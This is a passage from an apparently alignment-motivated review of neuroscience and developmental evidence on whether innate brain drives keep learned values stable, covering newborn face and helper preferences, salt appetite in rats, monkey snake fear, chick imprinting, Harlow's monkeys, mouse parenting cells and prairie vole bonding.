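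Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the two-system idea and thank him for help with the writing, so they did not arrive at it independently. Their contribution is to show that his division fits the mouse brain atlases, including the one behind their main comparison, which their own research groups produced. They go further than the data when they list compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the drives of the steering system. The cell counts are compatible with that list but would look much the same if the extra cell types only controlled reflexes.

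### Children born with very little cortex

If the steering system can evaluate events without much help from the cortex, a child who has almost no cortex should still have likes and dislikes. In a rare condition called hydranencephaly, a stroke or another medical problem shortly before or after birth destroys nearly all of the cortex, and fluid fills the space. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week in Florida with several affected families and observed one child from each. According to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*, the children were between one and five years old and lacked roughly 80 percent of the brain.

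Children with this condition sleep and wake, respond appropriately to some events around them, and express emotions and preferences, as a philosopher notes in the Philosophy of Brains blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) uses such clinical evidence and comparisons between vertebrates to argue that a system in the upper brainstem is organized for conscious function.

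It is hard to establish whether the children have conscious experiences, because they cannot describe any. The blog post proposes checking whether their sleep shows the same difference between dreaming and non-dreaming phases as other people's. The objection to the developmental existence proof does not depend on the answer. It depends on the observation that the children react to some events as good and to others as bad, since a circuit can reward or punish a learner whether or not it produces a feeling.

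Even so, the evidence is limited and comes from informal observation. Adults who love a child may see more in a smile than a stranger would. The surviving fifth of the brain can include parts of the learning system, such as the cerebellum, and a brain damaged this early may develop unusual connections. A preference for a familiar person would also require some learning. Still, a person can probably show pleasure and displeasure without most of the cortex. These cases cannot show whether those reactions keep values stable when concepts change, because a child with so little cortex probably forms few concepts.

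### Newborns and faces

Healthy newborns provide a different test because they have a cortex but have had little time to train it. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, showed 40 babies (median age nine minutes) a simple drawing of a face, two scrambled versions and a blank outline. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the face than to follow the other images.

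Psychologists largely ignored this result, partly because other studies had found that one-month-old babies did not prefer faces to scrambled faces. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, therefore repeated the experiment with 24 babies in their first hour of life. An experimenter who did not know which pattern was on the front of a head-shaped board moved it slowly in an arc around each baby. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 degrees and the blank board for 21 degrees. The presence of a pattern thus affected the babies' response much more than the arrangement of the features did, but the smaller effect was also statistically significant.

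The team then gave older babies two tests. In one, a chair slowly turned the baby away from a picture, and the researchers timed how long the baby kept turning back to look. In the other, the picture stayed in front of the baby, and they timed how long the baby looked at it.

| Age | Turning to follow a picture | Looking at a picture straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | Followed the face furthest | No preference |
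| 10 weeks | No preference | Looked longest at the face |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Looked least at the face |

In the youngest group, babies about four weeks old still favoured the face over two of the three other patterns, but babies five to six weeks old did not.

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, explain the results with two separate mechanisms. CONSPEC is an inborn detector that directs a baby's attention towards anything arranged like a face. Three dark blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth may be enough to trigger it. CONLERN learns what people look like from the faces the baby sees, and begins to affect where babies look when they are about two months old. In Byrnes's proposal about people, a crude inborn detector likewise helps to train a more capable learned one.

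Some researchers doubt that the inborn bias has anything to do with faces, because babies see poorly and might simply prefer patterns that are easy to see. Kathleen Kleiner tested this in 1987 with 48 babies about two days old. She showed them a drawing of a face and another picture that had the same mixture of coarse and fine detail but was not arranged like a face. The babies spent 69 percent of their looking time on the face, so visibility does not explain everything. But Morton and Johnson report that a checkerboard designed to be highly visible attracted babies far more than their standard face did.

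Another explanation is that babies prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, because that part of the visual field is more sensitive. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes a study in which newborns preferred such top-heavy patterns whether or not they looked like faces. By three months babies no longer have this general preference and look more at faces themselves, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*. Even a general bias could serve the purpose that Morton and Johnson propose for CONSPEC. It only has to pick out a parent's face from the things a baby normally sees, which rarely include artificial patterns such as checkerboards.

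The babies also probably didn't learn about faces in the minutes before the test. In the 1975 experiment, the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial masks. If learning were responsible, older newborns should show a stronger preference, but Morton and Johnson found, if anything, the opposite. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face are also drawn to face-like patterns, according to *Face detection mechanisms*.

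An inborn tendency to look at faces is not yet a value. Morton and Johnson warn that psychologists use "preference" to describe where a baby looks, without implying that the baby wants anything. The bias could ensure that a child learns a great deal about people without making the child care about them. For the child to care, the steering system would also have to reward something, such as a smile or a warm touch.

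The decline in the second month is also a problem for Byrnes's model, in which inborn detectors for people continue to correct the learned detector. They could not do this if they stopped working at six weeks. Researchers disagree about whether the maturing cortex suppresses the inborn bias or the bias persists and competes with newer habits of attention. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* reports that adults become aware more readily of the kinds of pattern that newborns prefer to look at, which favours the second possibility. This suggests that the detector survives, but it does not show that the detector still trains anything.

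### Whether babies prefer helpers

A more ambitious claim is that babies are born with the beginnings of moral judgment. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character with eyes trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. The babies could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

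If this were right, part of the fixed evaluator would respond to kindness between strangers. But later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results, so the ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories, organized a large replication with an agreed procedure. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) analysed the choices of 567 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old, from 37 laboratories. Of those who saw the climber helped and hindered, about 49 percent chose the helper, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

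In the same year, an experiment with much younger babies suggested the opposite. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Sicily. Each baby saw two looping animations side by side. In one, a grey ball tried to climb a slope and another ball pushed it up. In the other, the second ball pushed it down. Over two minutes, the 18 babies looked at the helping scene for 46 seconds on average and at the hindering scene for 30. For 18 other babies, the ball on the slope lay still instead of trying to climb, and these babies had no significant preference overall. A preregistered repeat with another 18 babies gave nearly the same result for the climbing ball, 45 seconds against 28.

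Several details weaken this evidence. In the first experiment, the difference was clear only in the first of two one-minute trials. In the first trial with the motionless ball, the babies looked longer at the downward push, which the researchers had not predicted. They could not repeat this control condition because Geraci was moving to another university. In each experiment, only 18 babies saw the climbing ball, and 14 of them looked longer at helping. Geraci and colleagues also accept that the babies may have been responding to how well the balls' movements matched, without any sense that one ball was behaving well.

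Hamlin discussed how to reconcile the newborn study with the ManyBabies result in *Episode 32* of It's Innate, a podcast on developmental psychology. She also described her recent trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. The difference in methods could matter, because the ManyBabies researchers asked babies to reach for a character, while the newborns only had to look at a scene. Looking and reaching also give different results in other studies, and a baby may look longer at something without wanting it.

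Other research suggests that babies notice helping but draw limited conclusions from it. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, babies looked more at helpers but did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* supports the idea that a baby who sees one character help another may conclude that the two are close, rather than that the helper is generally good.

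The failed replication of the hill experiment removes the best-known evidence that babies prefer those who treat others well, so arguments that human morality has an inborn basis can no longer rely on it. The evidence for inborn responses to faces, pain and comfort does not depend on that experiment, and moral judgment could still develop from those responses.

Byrnes's account can easily accommodate the ManyBabies result. In his model, a child comes to share other people's feelings by reusing circuits trained on the child's own feelings. This learning takes years, so it would not be surprising if a six-month-old were indifferent to the climber's troubles. The newborn result, if it holds up, would be harder for him to explain, because the grey balls had no faces or voices and the babies had hardly begun to learn about feelings.

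### Drives that change in strength

The strength of inborn drives changes over a lifetime, and even within a morning. A hungry toddler stops wanting milk after three cups. Chen and Macosko cite research on how the steering system changes in response to puberty, body fat and social dominance. Parenthood can change it too. A female rat that has never had young usually avoids pups at first, but starts caring for them around the time she gives birth.

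Chen and Macosko reconcile these changes with a mostly inborn steering system by distinguishing two kinds of change. They compare the steering system to business software, which updates its variables while its rules stay the same. A tax program, for example, can take a new figure for someone's income without anyone rewriting the tax rules. The cortex changes more like a neural network in training, which can come to represent things that nobody specified in advance.

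A simple formula shows the difference:

reward = h · m + s · a

Here m is the signal from the taste of milk, a is a sign of another person's approval, and h and s set how much m and a count, respectively. Hunger raises h and a full stomach lowers it, but m always responds to the same chemicals. Puberty might raise s. A hormone that did this could make a teenager care more about approval, but the learning system would still have to work out whose approval matters at a new school.

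On this view, "fixed evaluator" should mean a fixed rule that calculates reward from an event and the state of the body. The reward for a given event can still vary with the body's state. A fixed rule is enough to correct learned values when concepts change, because it does not depend on those concepts.

It also means that a fixed rule can change a person's values. Suppose that puberty raises s from 0.3 to 0.9, and that a child's learned value for the approval of classmates had settled at 0.3. With the learning rule used earlier for milk and a learning rate of 0.2, the value would rise to about 0.70 after five experiences of approval and 0.84 after ten, even if the teenager's idea of a classmate stayed the same. The same machinery that may protect values when concepts change can therefore also alter them on a biological schedule, and the claim that people's values persist from infancy to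 adulthood has to allow for such changes.

The comparison with software is only an analogy. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that experience changes how strongly steering circuits respond without giving them new triggers. Whether they gain new triggers is partly a matter of definition, because Byrnes assigns the circuits that learn them, the Thought Assessors, to the learning system. The boundary is still useful if steering circuits do keep the same triggers for life, which experimenters can test one circuit at a time.

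A rule that stays fixed may stop serving its original purpose. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still arrive at the same time of year. Chen and Macosko see a similar mismatch in people's appetite for processed sugar and in their use of social media.

### Inborn emotions or constructed ones

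Researchers largely agree that hunger and thirst are inborn drives, but they disagree about emotions such as fear, grief and love. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, argued that all mammals inherit seven emotional systems, which he called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. He located their core in the midbrain, hypothalamus and other regions below the cortex. When experimenters stimulate particular sites there, animals produce complete behaviours, such as an attack, and will work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. Panksepp and his colleagues also found that young rats still play after researchers remove their cortex soon after birth.

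The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks the inborn part is much less specific. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain keeps track of the body's condition, which a person feels as pleasant or unpleasant and as calm or agitated. The brain then interprets this feeling using learned concepts, many of them from the person's culture. A racing heart may be felt as fear in a dark street and as excitement at a concert. Barrett points out that people who report the same emotion differ widely in their heart rate, facial movements and brain activity, and that imaging studies have not found a brain region that is active only in fear. She accepts that animals have inborn circuits for freezing and fleeing, but objects to calling them fear circuits, because a person can be afraid without doing either.

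Part of this dispute is about words. Panksepp was mainly describing what animals do and the raw feelings he thought went with it, while Barrett is mainly describing what people mean when they say they are afraid or ashamed. Evidence that seems to decide between them often fits both. Chen and Macosko, for instance, mention patients who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Panksepp's supporters can treat this as the direct effect of an inborn circuit. Barrett's supporters can reply that an adult already has a concept of shame, and that the patient's brain may have applied it to a sudden unpleasant feeling.

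The two theories have different consequences for the stability of values. If Panksepp is right, the fixed evaluator has separate signals for caring and for being separated from someone, so missing a friend would hurt in a distinct way whatever a person came to believe about friendship. If Barrett is right, the evaluator supplies something more like a general sense of well-being or distress, which learned concepts shape into specific emotions. Suppose a woman grows up with a strong idea of family honour and later rejects it. Her relatives' disapproval may still upset her, but she may no longer feel it as shame or want to respond in the same way. On this account, the evaluator would firmly anchor values connected with food and warmth, but many social values would depend on learned concepts and could change with them, which the evaluator was supposed to prevent.

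Byrnes's model requires more than a single inborn scale from pleasant to unpleasant, because the steering system has to distinguish a friend's distress from the person's own, but it does not require an inborn circuit for every named emotion. Panksepp's evidence makes such specific signals plausible in mammals generally. It is less helpful with emotions like guilt or a sense of injustice, which are among those AI designers would most like to understand.

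### Inborn structure in the cortex

Byrnes's division also requires the cortex to learn its content from scratch, and a study of newborns gives some reason to doubt this. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the cortex of babies between one and five days old. Fifteen babies watched videos of a person moving their eyes and playing peekaboo, and videos of moving cogs and pistons. They looked at both for about the same time, but the faces produced a distinct response towards the back of the temporal lobes, in a region that in adults also responds to other people's faces and movements. In a second experiment with other babies, a moving arm did not produce this response.

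This could mean that genes prepare a part of the cortex for faces. But the response was stronger in babies who were more hours old, so a few days of looking at people may have been enough to train it. The inborn face detector below the cortex could have helped by directing the babies' attention. Geraci and colleagues suggest more inborn structure. They think visual areas of the cortex might distinguish helping from hindering without learning to, which would explain how a five-day-old could respond to animated balls.

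Chen and Macosko acknowledge that regions of the cortex differ in their proportions of cell types and in some of the genes their cells use. They regard these differences as adjustments to a shared learning method, like the settings an engineer chooses before training a network. Such settings could make one region better at learning about faces and another better at learning about sounds without containing any knowledge of either.

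If genes do prepare a particular patch of cortex for faces, they could also wire a reward to roughly that location. This would weaken Turner's argument that genes cannot find learned concepts, but only for the easiest cases, because an inborn detector can already pick out a face. No comparable evidence exists for a patch that represents friends or fairness in every newborn.

The objection to the developmental existence proof could hold even if the boundary is blurred, since a fixed evaluator might in principle lie partly in the cortex. It would have to keep responding to the same events while the concepts around it changed. A cortical response that grows within days of birth is a weak candidate, because experience may already be reshaping it. The circuits for taste, pain and hunger are much stronger candidates, but they cover only a small part of what adults care about.

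## Animal experiments that separate drives from learning

Experimenters can change an animal's drive without changing what it has learned, or the reverse. They have done this by bringing on a craving overnight, removing a small piece of brain, and editing a film so that a frightened monkey seems to be looking at flowers.

### A sudden need for salt

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they normally never run short of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to see what happens to a learned dislike when a new need arises. They fitted 12 rats with a thin tube leading into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the tube delivered a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever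 came with no liquid. The liquids arrived whether or not the rats touched the levers.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected them with two drugs that produce the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they showed the rats the levers again, without any liquid.

| Lever | Before the injections | First appearances afterwards |
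|---|---|---|
| Signals salt solution | Rats avoided it | Rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it |
| Signals sugar water | Rats approached and nibbled it | No significant change |
| Signals nothing | Rats almost never approached | No significant change |

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Until then, they had found the solution disgusting every time they tasted it. They did not taste it again until later that day, when they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as licking their paws, as before. Once the rats had recovered their salt balance, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

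The rats' knowledge of the lever stayed the same throughout the first test, and only their bodies had changed. The update rule used earlier for milk, V ← V + α(r − V), cannot explain this. Suppose the lever's learned value was −1 and the solution would now bring a reward of 1. V stays at −1 until the rat tastes the solution again. With a learning rate of 0.2, the next four tastes raise it to −0.60, −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18, so the lever becomes attractive only after the fourth.

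Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, which Zhang and colleagues had developed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here s is the lever, r is the value the rat has learned to associate with it, and κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. The last term, γV(s′), is the value of whatever comes later, scaled down by γ. In the rat's usual state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. In a made-up example, if r is −1, nothing comes later and salt shortage raises κ to 7.4, then log κ is about 2 and the lever's value rises from −1 to about 1.

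A general increase in κ would have made the sugar lever more attractive too, which did not happen. So κ has to depend on what the lever signals, and the rat must remember that it signals saltiness as well as that the experience was bad. The result can be written more simply as:

value = w · p

Here p is the learned prediction of a salty taste, and w is how much that taste is worth to the body at the moment, perhaps −1 when the rat has enough salt and 1 when it has too little. The same update rule now applies to p. Byrnes's sweater example works this way, since his steering system combines a learned prediction of warmth with its own information that the body is cold.

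A fixed evaluator is therefore more powerful than the milk example suggested, because it can change the value of something the animal already knows about without further learning. It can overturn a learned value as quickly as it can restore one. The rats lost their aversion to the lever but kept an inborn rule about when salt is worth having.

Robinson and Berridge accept that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for their rats to treat another lever as attractive. In other laboratories, rats did not choose actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again while short of it. Robinson and Berridge think those rats relied on the remembered value of an action, whereas their own rats had a distinctive signal in front of them. But the basic effect does not depend on levers. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which rats drank a sour or bitter liquid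 that had once contained salt but no longer did, before they had tasted salt while short of it.

Experience can also change salt appetite. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood et al., 2014) found that adult rats wanted less salt after a day of drinking salt solution. The brain circuit responsible for salt appetite is also uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found the greatest increase in nerve-cell activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite.

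### Fear learned from edited film

No sense organ detects that a snake is dangerous the way the tongue detects salt. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory will usually reach past a toy snake for food without hesitating. If they watch another monkey panic at the sight of a snake, most soon become afraid too.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that seemed to frighten another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the footage to replace these with smaller toy snakes in one version and silk flowers in the other. The monkey on the screen behaved identically in both versions.

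Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys, which had no experience of snakes or flowers, watched one version or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session had two films, each with six one-minute scenes of fear. The experimenters then placed a toy snake or flowers in an open box with food on a ledge behind it. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over for the food, up to a minute, and recorded signs of fear such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

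The monkeys that had seen the snake films took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and they showed more signs of fear. Those that had seen the flower films reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each monkey saw both toys on film, one with a frightened monkey and the other with a calm one. The monkeys that saw fear of the crocodile became slower to reach over it. They also showed more of the other signs of fear, but this increase narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0126, against 0.0125). The monkeys that saw fear of the rabbit did not become afraid of either toy. This makes it unlikely that watching a frightened monkey, whatever it fears, makes monkeys nervous of anything that looks like a reptile.

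So these monkeys seem to have had an inborn readiness to learn a fear of snakes, though they were not born with the fear itself. The sight of another monkey's fear was probably the unpleasant event that trained them. Cook and Mineka saw some of the watching monkeys retreat from the screen or look away, but could not measure this systematically.

This readiness has two main explanations. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose that evolution gave mammals a fear module, a specialized circuit centred on the amygdala. It responds automatically to things that threatened their ancestors, and conscious thought has little control over it. Someone with such a module might still flinch at a snake after learning it is harmless.

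The rival explanation is that the inborn bias lies in attention rather than fear. The visual system picks out snake-like shapes, so a person or monkey is more likely to be looking at the snake when something frightening happens. Ordinary learning then connects the snake with the fright. In 2008 the psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache found that young children and adults spotted a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. Quick detection does not require fear, so the result fits the attention account well.

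An earlier result from Cook and Mineka counts against a simple version of that account. When pictures of snakes or flowers signalled a reward instead of a threat, monkeys learned at about the same rate from both. If snakes merely attracted more attention, the monkeys should have learned faster from the snake pictures. But a monkey working for food has a reason to study whatever is on the screen, so this task may have been a poor test of what it notices first. The monkey results also may not fully apply to people. Dubi and colleagues reported in 2008 that toddlers became wary of a toy after their mothers reacted to it with fear, whether or not it was the kind of thing people commonly fear.

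If the attention account is right, the steering system has no built-in response to snakes. It supplies distress when others are distressed, and vision helps determine what the distress becomes attached to. In either case the fear comes from experience, so if an animal's idea of snakes later changed, it would stay afraid of them only if the inborn part acted again or the old fear survived by itself. Cook and Mineka did not test this. In related experiments, they and their colleagues found that monkeys still feared snakes three months after learning to, but this does not show what maintains the fear.

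### Chicks and the stuffed hen

Byrnes used the gosling's attachment to its mother to illustrate how a crude inborn detector might train a more capable learned one. Much of the detailed evidence on imprinting comes from work on chickens by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson, Brian McCabe, Johan Bolhuis and others at Cambridge.

*Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes an experiment in which researchers kept newly hatched chicks in the dark for about a day. They then showed some chicks a rotating red box and others a rotating stuffed hen of the jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. A third group saw only white light. Either 2 or 24 hours later, the researchers put the chicks in a wheel that recorded their attempts to run towards the box or the hen.

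Chicks trained with the hen favoured it more strongly than chicks trained with the box. But by the later test, preferences in every group had shifted towards the hen, even among chicks that had seen only light. The difference between the trained groups stayed about the same. The effects of training and an inborn attraction therefore seem to add up, and the attraction seems to grow during the second day after hatching.

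Surgery can separate a chick's learned preference from its innate one. The learned preference depends on a small region of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). McCabe (2019) reports in *Visual Imprinting in Birds* that removing the IMM was very effective at eliminating a preference for a box or cylinder, but only partly eliminated a preference for a stuffed hen, because a chick without an IMM is still drawn to hen-like shapes. The chicks could still learn to tell two pictures apart, so the operation did not simply make them blind or incapable of learning.

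A chick with an intact brain can also recognize an individual hen. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed hen, chicks preferred it to another with similar plumage. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that removing the IMM before training abolished this ability. He also describes a nerve poison that impairs imprinting but not the attraction to hens, which is further evidence that the two have different mechanisms.

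The inborn attraction extends to a stuffed duck and even to a stuffed polecat, which eats chickens. Johnson and Horn concluded that chicks respond to the head and neck, though *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that their evidence was mostly indirect. Chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator do not develop the attraction, but handling them and putting them in a running wheel brings it out, even in darkness. It is inborn in the sense that a chick needs no experience of hens, but some stimulation has to trigger it.

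From this limited start, a young bird can become attached to something abstract. In a 2016 experiment that McCabe describes, ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects that were either the same shape or different shapes. When they then chose between a new matching pair and a new mismatched pair, they tended to follow the kind they had imprinted on. The results were similar for colour. Genes could not have wired the urge to follow directly to "two things of the same shape", so learning must have made the connection. Ducklings can evidently solve a small-scale version of the symbol grounding problem.

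The chick experiments also count against Byrnes's suggestion that the gosling's detector stops training for good after a critical period. Chicks that have imprinted on one object normally avoid others, but after long enough exposure they can come to prefer a second one. If they then spend three days alone, they tend to go back to preferring the first. So, at least in chickens, the first attachment is durable but can still change.

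Chicks' attraction to hens, like newborns' interest in faces, may only help the young animal to learn, without rewarding it. An object does become rewarding once a chick has imprinted on it, but that reward depends on learning. In one experiment, chicks pressed a pedal to see a coloured object, and after an hour's exposure they chose the familiar colour.

### Cloth and wire mothers

The inborn source of comfort is easier to identify in Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys. In the 1950s, many psychologists thought that babies love their mothers because their mothers feed them. The update rule leads to the same conclusion if milk is the only reward, since a mother's face and voice reliably come before the milk.

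Harlow took eight rhesus monkeys from their mothers soon after birth and gave each one two artificial mothers. One was bare wire and the other had a soft cloth covering. Four of the monkeys got milk from the wire mother, and the other four got it from the cloth mother. Both mothers were always available, so any difference between the groups would show the effect of food.

Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. Infants that fed from the wire mother went to her to drink and then returned to the cloth one. When Harlow frightened monkeys with a moving toy, they also ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. Soft contact was a stronger source of attachment than food. His laboratory later found that warmth and rocking mattered too.

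One monkey was born a month early, before Harlow had finished a face for its cloth mother, so the mother's head was a plain wooden ball. After about six months, Harlow gave the monkey two cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned their heads around until it could see only the blank side. It had apparently learned what a mother looked like from the one it had held. This is only one animal, but it suggests that touch can attach a young monkey to an appearance that evolution did not prepare it for.

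This is close to what the objection to the developmental existence proof requires. Like the taste of milk, the feel of something soft can keep rewarding the infant while its concept of a mother develops. But despite their contact with cloth, many of the monkeys later behaved abnormally with other monkeys and had trouble mating or caring for young. A fixed source of comfort was enough to create an attachment, but to develop normally the monkeys also needed companions that responded to them.

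### Cells that change how mice treat pups

Harlow changed what his animals could touch without manipulating their brains. Experimenters can now change the activity of particular cells in a mouse's hypothalamus while keeping its surroundings the same.

A virgin female mouse will usually carry a stray pup back to the nest, whereas a virgin male will often attack it. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* describes how the male starts retrieving pups after he has mated and lived with a female. In 2014 Wu and colleagues identified cells that help control this behaviour. The cells lie in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, and produce the signalling molecule galanin.

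When Wu and colleagues destroyed these cells, both males and females became much worse parents, according to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*. When they activated the cells with light in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and began to groom them. These males had not had time to learn anything new about pups. The same sounds and smells now triggered a different response, much as the salt lever did in Robinson and Berridge's rats.

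Hormones can act on the same cells. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that the hormone prolactin excited 11 of the 13 galanin cells tested in brain tissue from virgin male mice. This is a plausible example of the changes in strength described earlier.

A circuit might make a mouse groom a pup without making it value the pup. Kohl and colleagues partly addressed this possibility in 2018 by stimulating different branches of the galanin cells. One branch increased grooming, and another made mice work harder to reach pups, which looks more like a motive. But these cells do not work in isolation. The review *Parenting* warns that no single group of cells need be necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and describes a model in which one pathway promotes parenting and another suppresses it.

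The mouse experiments are strong evidence that an inborn part of the brain can control how an animal treats its young. They are weaker evidence that this part keeps values stable, since in ordinary life it switches a male from attacking pups to caring for them. His treatment of pups depends on mating and company, and that dependence stays constant.

### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

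If social attachment depended on one such circuit, disabling it should prevent animals from becoming attached. The best-known candidate is the system that responds to oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. Much of the evidence comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. Researchers measure the bond by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger and timing how long it huddles with each.

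For years, experiments consistently linked oxytocin to bonding in prairie voles. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes how infusing oxytocin into the brains of females whose ovaries had been removed led them to prefer a partner, and how adding a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented this. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens also behaved more affectionately towards their partners.

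In 2023 Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors. Both males and females still formed pair bonds. The earlier results can still be right, because an animal that has lacked the receptor since conception may develop other ways to form a bond, whereas a drug acts suddenly on an adult brain that has come to rely on the receptor. A drug may also affect receptors other than its target. Vasopressin, a closely related hormone, may substitute for oxytocin, since blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating can prevent male voles from preferring their partners. Some researchers still regard oxytocin as essential. *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, a 2026 review, describes vole pair bonds as relying on it.

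Early experience also affects how voles bond, so the receptors are not the whole explanation. Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015), in *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, separated vole pups from their families for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults, the isolated females were less likely to form a preference for a partner, although their oxytocin receptor density was no different. Among the isolated females, those with more receptors in the nucleus accumbens spent a larger share of their time huddling with the partner, so the receptors may protect some voles against the effects of early isolation.

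The gene-edited voles rule out the simplest version of the objection, in which human attachment lasts because one inborn circuit never changes, but not a version in which any of several overlapping signals, such as touch, warmth, smell and different hormones, might be enough. Byrnes's model allows for this overlap, which would make attachment more robust but also makes the claim harder to test. If removing one signal leaves attachment intact, a defender can always say that another has taken over, so a convincing test would have to specify in advance which signals matter and disable them together.

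### How little the animals' concepts change

These experiments alter a drive, a signal or a part of the brain, but leave most of the animal's knowledge of the world unchanged. A rat that lacks salt still understands its cage and levers the same way, and a male mouse whose galanin cells are active may still perceive a pup as it did before. The experiments can therefore show that inborn circuits influence learned values, but they are a poor guide to what happens when an animal has to represent the world in new terms.

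McCabe describes a 1974 experiment in which D. F. Chantrey changed whether chicks treated two objects as one kind of thing. Some chicks saw the objects alternate, each for about seven seconds with short gaps between, while others saw them in half-hour blocks. The total time with each object was the same for both groups. Chantrey then gave the chicks food for choosing one object over the other. Those that had seen rapid alternation took longer to learn the difference, apparently because they had put both objects into a single category and then had to split it.

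In a later version, Honey and Bateson (1996) used two views of a model hen, and gentle heat instead of food. Again, chicks that had seen the views in quick succession were slower to tell them apart. The experimenters changed a concept while keeping the reward constant, as in the example of the toddler learning to distinguish milk from soya. However, the chicks had to revise only one category, and the experimenters did not first give them a lasting value and then compare what became of it with and without the reward. The objection requires that comparison across a much larger change in concepts, and none of these animal studies makes it.

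## Human cases in which drives, care or concepts are altered

Neglect, illness, injury and medication sometimes alter one part of a person's mind much more than the rest. If innate drives keep human values stable, altering someone's drives should change what they care about, even if they understand the world as well as before. But a person who loses concepts should still care about many of the same things, because hunger, pain and the comfort of company don't depend on knowing what things are called.

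| Case | What is altered | What stays largely intact |
|---|---|---|
| Infancy in an institution | Care from a steady adult | Inborn drives, as far as anyone can tell |
| Callous-unemotional traits | Response to other people's feelings | Knowledge of what others feel |
| Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease | Reward signals | Most knowledge of the world |
| Prefrontal damage in infancy | The link between reward and concepts | General intelligence and simple reactions |
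| Semantic dementia | Concepts | Memory for recent events |
| Behavioural frontotemporal dementia | Concern for others, appetite and restraint | Many concepts, at first |

These cases are harder to interpret than the animal experiments because neglect also slows a child's thinking and a disease can spread through both learning and steering circuits.

### Children in Romanian institutions

The best human evidence about care comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001. At that time, the Romanian state placed many abandoned babies in institutions where staff worked in shifts, and few of the children had an adult they could regard as their own. Earlier studies followed children adopted from such institutions, but those children might have differed from the ones left behind. In one study, for example, redheaded children rarely became available for adoption.

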